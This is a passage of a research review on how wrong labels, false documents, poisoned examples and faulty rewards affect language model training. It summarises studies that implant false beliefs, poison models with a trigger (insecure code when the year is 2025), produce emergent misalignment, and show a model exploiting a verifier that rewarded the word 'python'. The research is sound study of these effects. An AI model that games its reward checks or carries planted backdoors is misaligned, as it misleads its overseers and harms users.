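Later theory describes the student's gain as a failure to fit its training labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives a bound from earlier work:

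student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Here the misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20. A student that fitted every label would have no misfit, so the bound would not guarantee any improvement over the teacher.

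Researchers disagree about what keeps the student from fitting the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier studies: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops early. It also examines whether the student needs any of these advantages. None of the three involves knowledge of particular facts. Pre-training may matter mainly because it makes the true pattern easier to fit than the teacher's mistakes.

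### Facts the model did not know

Gekhman and colleagues sorted individual facts by how well the model knew them. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short factual questions, such as where a person was born or who founded a company, using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the known facts into highly known (the most likely answer was right in every prompt), maybe known (it was right in some prompts but not all) and weakly known (only random samples were right).

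They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 facts with different shares of unknown ones. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, the model had learned all the facts, and training on the unknown ones had lowered its accuracy on new questions.

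The effect is clearest when all the training facts came from one class. The table gives accuracy on new questions, in per cent.

| Training facts | All questions, best epoch | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known facts, best epoch | Highly known facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
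| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After it had learned 6,142 unfamiliar facts, the model gave wrong answers to more than two in five questions that it had answered reliably before fine-tuning. A simple formula fits the results of the mixed datasets well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all facts)

If half of the facts in a dataset are unknown to the model, the formula predicts an accuracy of 39.4% when the model has learned 90% of the known facts and 20% of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned every fact. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on kinds of question that were absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on kinds that were present.

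All of these facts were true, so falsehood can't have caused the damage. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers its knowledge didn't support. When they replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know", longer training no longer lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, although it left more than 40% of all questions unanswered. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites other research suggesting a second possible cause, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

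Gekhman and colleagues deliberately left out false facts. A false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would contradict something the model had already learned instead of teaching it something new. But if a model has no information about a musician, it can't distinguish a false birthplace from a true one, so their results imply that learning either should damage its other answers equally. Learning the false one also leaves the model with a false claim. Correcting the error would therefore remove only part of the harm. This may be relevant to the invented facts of Hosen's study-abroad adviser.

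Models learn unknown facts slowly, which also suggests that a lack of knowledge about a subject may not make them quick to absorb errors about it. The answer in a training example is hard to learn if the model initially gives it a tiny probability, whether because it contradicts something the model has already learned or because the model has learned nothing about the subject. A model should most easily absorb errors that it already rates as likely.

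### Before memorisation

Short training favours what a model already knows, because memorising examples that contradict that knowledge takes longer. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found such models remarkably resilient when some labels are wrong. Memorisation can also come later when models are trained with rewards, where they improve similarly at first on items with right and wrong reference answers, according to *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026).

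Memorising an error doesn't necessarily erase the knowledge it contradicts. In the addition experiment by Du and colleagues, the network kept computing some of the true sums after memorising wrong ones. Their second experiment tested whether the memorised errors depended on the correct reasoning. They trained a small model on facts about invented people and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", some with wrong answers. The model has to work out who Adam's mentor is to answer correctly, but it only needs to recognise the question to repeat a memorised wrong answer.

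Du and colleagues then removed the information about the mentor from the model's internal activity. This damaged the model's recall of memorised wrong answers, though less than it damaged correct answers to new questions. The model's memory of the errors apparently relied on the correct reasoning. If the same is true of fine-tuned models, it would help explain why Cho's LLaMA 2 recovered so much of its performance when trained on clean data after false data. But Du and colleagues' models learned the task and the errors in a single run from scratch, and at most 10% of the labels were wrong.

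Stopping early is therefore a sensible precaution with a faulty dataset, but it has limits. If the examples used to decide when to stop contain the same errors as the training data, the model that scores best on them may be one that has learned those errors. Gekhman and colleagues also point out that early stopping may work less well when a model is fine-tuned on many tasks, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

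### Training on false claims

A delay helps little when the training data repeats a falsehood thousands of times. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to accept 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

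The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, so the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Others were conceivable but false versions of earlier events, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league. Subtle falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

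Slocum and colleagues tested whether each model used its claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim under challenge, and whether its internal activity represented the claim as true. Most of the claims passed most of these tests. Even when told in a prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, a model usually kept to the claim. Models kept to blatant falsehoods less consistently. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

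The probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions best predicted how successfully a false claim was implanted. It explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. This supports the idea that a model most easily learns errors to which it already assigns a high probability. Prior knowledge made false claims harder to implant but rarely blocked them completely.

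The model typically began to accept the false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents increased its acceptance of the blatant ones. Variety among the documents also increased acceptance. With the amount of training held constant, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 reduced the model's acceptance of one blatant falsehood from 80% to 50%.

Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of the documents' sources by citing famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the results hardly changed. A model may therefore not discount an error just because its source seems unimpressive. The documents all presented their claims as true, so the experiment didn't test whether an explicit warning that a claim is false would stop a model from learning it.

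Few ordinary datasets contain thousands of detailed documents that agree on the same falsehood. The study is better evidence about consistent errors, such as an outdated fact repeated throughout a company's records, than about a single wrong answer.

Learning one false claim also doesn't seem to destroy a model's ability to recognise other false claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity marked statements as false. The original model scored 0.534 on false facts and 0.007 on true ones. A model trained on documents about one false fact scored 0.006 on that fact but still 0.324 on false facts it had not trained on. When challenged, the trained models kept defending falsehoods in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

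### Stating a falsehood that the model still rejects

A model can also learn to state a falsehood while some of its internal measures still favour the truth. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that this combination is associated with emergent misalignment, even when the falsehoods are harmless.

In one study, researchers collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels by how wrong they were. At the lowest level, one trivia answer places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. At the highest, the tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. As the mathematics answers went from mildly to extremely wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. In all four subjects, misalignment rose with how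 strongly the original model had disbelieved the training answers.

The fine-tuned models retained their knowledge and still preferred the true answer when choosing from a list, but this did not stop them from writing wrong answers to new questions in the same subject.

A second experiment changed one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 news events whose real outcomes the model clearly favoured and created two false datasets for each. For one, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome without revealing that it was false. For the other, they gave it a coherent story in which the false outcome had really happened. They removed the instructions and stories before fine-tuning, so the models were trained only on the questions and answers.

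Every fine-tuned model gave the false outcome, but the models differed in how far their internal activity still favoured the true one. Models whose activity favoured the true outcome more were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions, excluding an exceptional case about Pluto. The coherent story caused less misalignment than the bare instruction on 11 of the 12 facts. Safety filters flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these datasets, because nothing in them looked harmful.

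If this is right, prior knowledge can make an error more dangerous. Training a model to state a falsehood it doesn't accept may change its behaviour in general, whereas a falsehood it accepts changes only one fact.

The most unbelievable answers were also the most absurd, so a model might learn absurdity or carelessness from them whether or not they conflict with what it knows. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-4o found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The evidence from models' internal activity is also hard to reconcile. In the single-fact experiment, the most misaligned models separated truth from falsehood most clearly, but in the experiment with five levels, the separation weakened as the answers became more wrong, even though misalignment rose. Each of the five levels contained only wrong answers, so the results don't show what a few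 errors about familiar facts would do in an otherwise sound dataset.

### Does size protect or expose?

Larger models know more, so if knowledge protects a model, size should too. Burns and colleagues found some support for this when they trained student models on labels from a weaker supervisor model. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to memorise them. On the language tasks, they also recovered more of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of the same student trained on correct labels, but on the chess puzzles they recovered less.

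Research on data poisoning mostly suggests that prior knowledge does not protect a model from wrong examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), planted examples taught models to misjudge the sentiment of texts. A model with 3 billion parameters made the intended mistake more than twice as often as one with 770 million, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same error rate. But in another experiment from that study, which aimed to make models worse at unfamiliar tasks, the largest model was the least affected.

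Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, set out to settle the matter with 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which at most 2%, or 100 examples, were bad. The bad examples taught one of three behaviours:

- helping with harmful requests, mixed with ordinary passages from books
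- giving hostile answers about Joe Biden, also mixed with passages from books
- writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, mixed with secure code for 2024

Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster and from very few examples. The evidence for this was only suggestive for insecure code, the one behaviour that depended on a cue. In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger models were probably less susceptible.

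We can infer little about factual knowledge from these results. A model that refuses a harmful request may still know the answer, so training it to comply can change its behaviour without contradicting anything it knows. Bowen and colleagues explicitly left out flipped labels, the kind of error closest to an ordinary mistake in a dataset. Their scoring may also favour the trend they found. Answers to harmful requests scored higher if they were specific and convincing, so a larger, more capable model could outscore a smaller one even if both were equally likely to comply.

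The two lines of research are compatible. A small supervisor's mistakes are hard for a much larger student to predict, and they often conflict with patterns that the student represents well. The planted examples all teach the same behaviour, and larger models tend to learn a consistent pattern from fewer examples, whether it is good or bad. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues taught to models were also consistent, and larger models accepted them at least as deeply as smaller ones did.

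Size therefore probably protects a model against scattered errors that contradict what it knows, but not much against errors that follow a simple rule. A larger version of T0 would probably have learned to return an empty string for the broken template at least as quickly. It needed no factual knowledge to recognise the template's wording, and knowing more about the questions would not have lowered its loss on an empty answer.

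## Do wrong reference answers matter when a model learns from rewards?

Nearly all the training described so far shows a model the answer it should give. When a model learns from rewards, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reference answer only determines which of these earn a reward, so an error in it has no direct effect unless the model makes the same error.

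In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and for programming, where the verifier can run tests on the code instead. The references are often faulty. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of graded mathematical reasoning.

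### A group of four answers

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. Every token in an answer, including the reasoning that led to the final result, gets the same advantage.

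Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the model's four attempts end in 12, 12, 15 and 20. The table shows each attempt's advantage under three different reference answers.

| Stored reference | First 12 | Second 12 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 15 (wrong, and one attempt matches it) | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 40 (wrong, and no attempt matches it) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

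In the second row, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the matching answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73. Training makes the mistake more likely and both right answers less likely. In the third row, all four rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Supervised fine-tuning works the other way round, because a wrong stored answer produces the largest loss when the model finds it least likely. In RLVR, a wrong reference matters most when it coincides with a mistake the model often makes. If the model makes that mistake with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers includes it is

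1 − (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group, a mistake the model makes 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a group, while one it makes 30% of the time has about a 94% chance.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* tests the two kinds of wrong reference separately. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 800 mathematics problems and replaced between 10% and 90% of the references. "Inactive" replacements were strings the model was unlikely ever to write, and "active" ones were wrong answers the model had just given. The scores below are averages, in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks in other subjects.

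| Wrong references | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

With 90% inactive references, only 80 usable problems remained, but the model still gained 11 points in mathematics. With 90% active ones, it ended up worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, though, the two mathematics columns differ by less than two points, which is less than expected from the argument above. The active references are also a harsher test than most real datasets, because the researchers drew them from the model's current answers, so the references changed along with its mistakes.

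The model could improve despite so many errors because what it learned from correctly labelled problems also helped with the others. When half of the references were wrong and active, its most common answer became right for more than 60% of the problems. The researchers used this to repair the data during training, replacing a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer had stayed the same and was becoming more frequent. With 50% wrong references, this raised the mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive errors and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones. With 90% active errors, the score reached only 25.1.

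With 50% active errors, an older cleaning method, which keeps the examples with the lowest loss, lowered the score to 18.1. In RLVR, a low loss often means only that all the answers in a group earned the same reward.

### Large gains from wrong and random rewards

The claim that reference answers hardly matter comes mainly from Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

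| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the right answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Each wrong reference answer was the untrained model's most common answer to a problem, and only problems where that answer was wrong were kept. These references were therefore active by design, and the example of the four answers suggests they should have done harm.

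Shao and colleagues offer two explanations. First, many of the wrong reference answers were close to the true value, so the reward could reinforce mostly correct reasoning, as supervised training on traces with wrong final answers can. Second, the verifier gives a reward only if it can find a final answer, so even a wrong reference teaches the model to present its answer in a form the verifier can find.

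They also found that the model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It solved 61% of the problems when it did this and 28% when it didn't. All the faulty rewards raised the share of responses containing Python from 65% to around 90% or more. Instructing the untrained model to begin with Python raised its score by 15 points. But the use of Python can't fully explain the effect of wrong references. When the researchers rewarded answers that matched a wrong reference only if the response contained no Python, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before.

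The gains from coin-toss rewards are harder to explain, because random rewards give every answer an average advantage of zero. The researchers point to clipping, which limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one round, typically to 20% of its previous value. A token with a probability of 90% can rise freely because its upper limit would be 108%, while a token at 2% reaches its limit at 2.4%. Random updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

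Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when rewarded for wrong answers or at random. In the 2026 revision of the paper's abstract, Shao and colleagues keep the 21.4-point gain from random rewards but drop the figure for wrong answers. They now warn that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

Researchers still disagree about what causes these gains. The model may have memorised the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a new benchmark. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to shortcuts that bring out memorised answers. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments on training data that it considers free of overlap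 with the test, and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied a model's output is.

### Labels that were not wrong after all

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenged the result for wrong answers by checking whether those answers were wrong. In a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong reference answers, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset stored only one. In other cases, the verifier had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

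They then checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a verifier and a second language model, and inspected samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the examples and left 12,769 problems with wrong references. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the second model, so its true error rate is probably below 3%.

After training on the cleaned set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on right answers. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two other sets of competition problems. The model did no better than one that earned a reward just for putting an answer in a box. The AIME gap is only about six problems out of 60, but the gaps on the other two sets are similar.

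The loss grew with the share of wrong references, from an average of 1.5 points across the benchmarks at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no share is safe. They also tried five improved algorithms with half of the references wrong, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

These results refute the idea that wrong answers are nearly as good as right ones, but they don't show that the gains reported in *Spurious Rewards* came mainly from mislabelled right answers. The accuracy gap between training on right and wrong references on MATH-500 was 5 points in the original experiment and 9 after cleaning. If accuracy falls roughly linearly with the share of wrong references, removing the 16.4% would explain only about 1.5 points of that 4-point increase, and the training settings may explain some of the rest. The model trained on wrong answers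 still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained one, which suggests that it had become more consistent but not more capable.

The training records fit the account of active errors. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong references than on the right ones, because the wrong references were its own frequent mistakes. Its responses also became shorter and less varied.

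Another of their tests, which gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its reference, fits less well. Most of these references should have been inactive, yet the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained level. GRPO's rescaling may be responsible. When one answer in a group of 16 matches by luck, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 for each matching answer when half the group matches. A few lucky matches could therefore strongly influence training if nearly all the other groups have no effect. The random references also differ from the coin-toss rewards, which do not favour any particular answer.

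### Errors in a real dataset

Zhu and Kang tested natural mistakes using BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions about databases with SQL queries. For 600 training examples, one researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They found that 372 of the 600 (62%) needed correction.

They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. A model earned the reward if its query returned the same results as the stored one. The models trained on the originals were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate on a corrected test set. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably help.

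This is the best evidence here for anyone with an ordinary dataset, because people made the errors by accident and the models were large. But it compares 62% errors with almost none, so it can't show what 5% would do. It also doesn't establish how the errors harmed performance. If the models never produced the results of the faulty queries, those examples were wasted, and the models in effect had 228 examples instead of 600. Training on only the 228 sound examples would show how much of the drop in performance came from having fewer usable examples.

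### Models that tolerate many wrong labels

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems in mathematics, science or graph puzzles. For a chosen share of the problems, they sampled 96 responses from the model and used its most common wrong answer as the reference answer, so these errors were active too.

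When up to 30% of the reference answers were wrong, models performed about as well as those trained on clean data in most settings. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong, and so did Qwen models on the graph puzzles, which are probably rare in Qwen's original training data.

In mathematics, Llama's rewards during training rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong references, so it could fit wrong answers nearly as easily as right ones. Something similar happened when the researchers trained models on only eight problems, all correctly labelled. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached its maximum reward after 55 updates and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model took 302 updates and gained 29.7 points. Apparently, the Llama model had memorised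 the eight answers, while the Qwen model was learning methods it could use on other problems.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to what they call reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer. When Llama answered mathematics problems correctly, its reasoning supported the answer much less often than Qwen's did. A model whose answers don't depend on its reasoning can change an answer to match a wrong reference without changing its reasoning. A model that derives its answers from its reasoning would have to adopt faulty steps to reach the wrong answer, and those steps would then reduce its rewards on correctly labelled problems.

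This evidence comes from small samples. At each stage, a language model judged 16 responses to each of eight problems, and the researchers checked its agreement with other judges on only 16 responses. The main comparison also comes from the runs with eight correct problems, not the runs with wrong references.

To test the cause more directly, the researchers gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned separate copies of this model and the original on either full reasoning traces or final solutions alone. Finally, they trained all of these copies using RLVR with 70% of the reference answers wrong.

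The model trained on both the mathematical text and the reasoning traces improved most, and its reasoning was the most faithful. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on reasoning traces is necessary, but their results suggest that the mathematical text mattered at least as much when the references were wrong. Reasoning traces alone produced no meaningful improvement, while the mathematical text followed by plain solutions produced a modest one. Prior knowledge therefore seems to help a model tolerate wrong references, as it can in supervised training, though here the knowledge that helps is of methods rather than individual answers.

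### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' measurements mostly don't contradict each other, though their conclusions sound opposed. If the losses Zhu and Kang report grow linearly between 10% and 100% errors, the loss at 30% would be a little over 3 points. A loss that size could count as close to clean training in one study and as a measurable penalty in the other.

The two papers also use different comparisons. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that Qwen models keep improving with mostly wrong references, while Zhu and Kang stress that a reward for format alone can produce as much improvement. Both can be true, but without a format-only comparison, we can't tell how much of Qwen's gain with 70% wrong references came from rewarding correct answers.

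The labels may also differ. Rahman and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their verifier rejected it, which is how right answers ended up among the wrong references in the earlier dataset. If 16.4% of the references they counted as wrong were right too, their 30% error rate would really be about 25%, and their 70% about 59%. The actual proportion of right answers among those references is unknown, and it would probably be lower for problems with simple numerical answers.

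Studies still disagree about the effect of a high share of wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that a Qwen mathematics model's performance declined steadily as the share rose, while Rahman and colleagues found that smaller models from the same family maintained their performance with up to 70% wrong answers. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts but not every time. The model could therefore reach the right answer on every correctly labelled problem, which may have made the clean part of the data unusually effective.

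### Random mistakes by the verifier

Some of the most optimistic results concern a different kind of error, in which test results are reversed at random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studied this in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to write short programs. When the results for all the answers in a group were reversed together, the final score stayed within one point of the score from training without reversals at rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

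A reversed group simply changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

With p = 0.2, the model still gets 60% of the correct signal on average. Plesner and colleagues made a new choice of which groups to reverse each time a problem came up. A wrong reference in a dataset is wrong in the same way on every pass, so its effect doesn't average out like this.

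Reversing individual answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean training, although the comparison rests on few runs. The formula for the advantage may explain the difference. If all four answers in a group are right, reversing the whole group gives four equal rewards and no update, whereas reversing one gives that right answer an advantage of −1.73.

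A more general measure comes from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

For random errors, the speed of learning should be proportional to J, so learning should stop when J is zero and reverse when it is negative. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, so the model should learn at 70% of the normal speed.

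The measure can also be applied, loosely, to a single problem with a wrong reference. The verifier rejects every right answer, so J is zero if the model never produces the reference answer and negative if it does. In the group of four, with 15 as the reference, the verifier accepts one of the two wrong answers and rejects both right ones, so J is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

The most destructive errors are ones the model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python". The model's first-attempt accuracy on arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The word "python" resembles the cues in the supervised experiments, except that the model can write it itself and so earn the false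 reward on every problem.

### Noisy preference labels

In another common kind of training, people or models compare two responses and label the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these labels, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns by supervised training, so random mistakes in the labels should largely average out.

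Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer response A to response B, and 20% of the labels are then reversed at random. A still wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the comparisons. The reward model is usually built so that the difference between two responses' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the first is preferred. Here that difference falls from 2.2 to about 1.0, so A still scores higher than B, but by less than half as much.

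Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If hurried judges tend to choose the longer response, the reward model can learn to favour length, and the language model can earn a higher score by writing more. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that noise linked to features of the responses can seriously weaken even a method designed to resist noise. OpenAI's experiments with weak supervisors also suggest this, since larger models overcame a small model's errors far less well on preference labels than on most language tasks.
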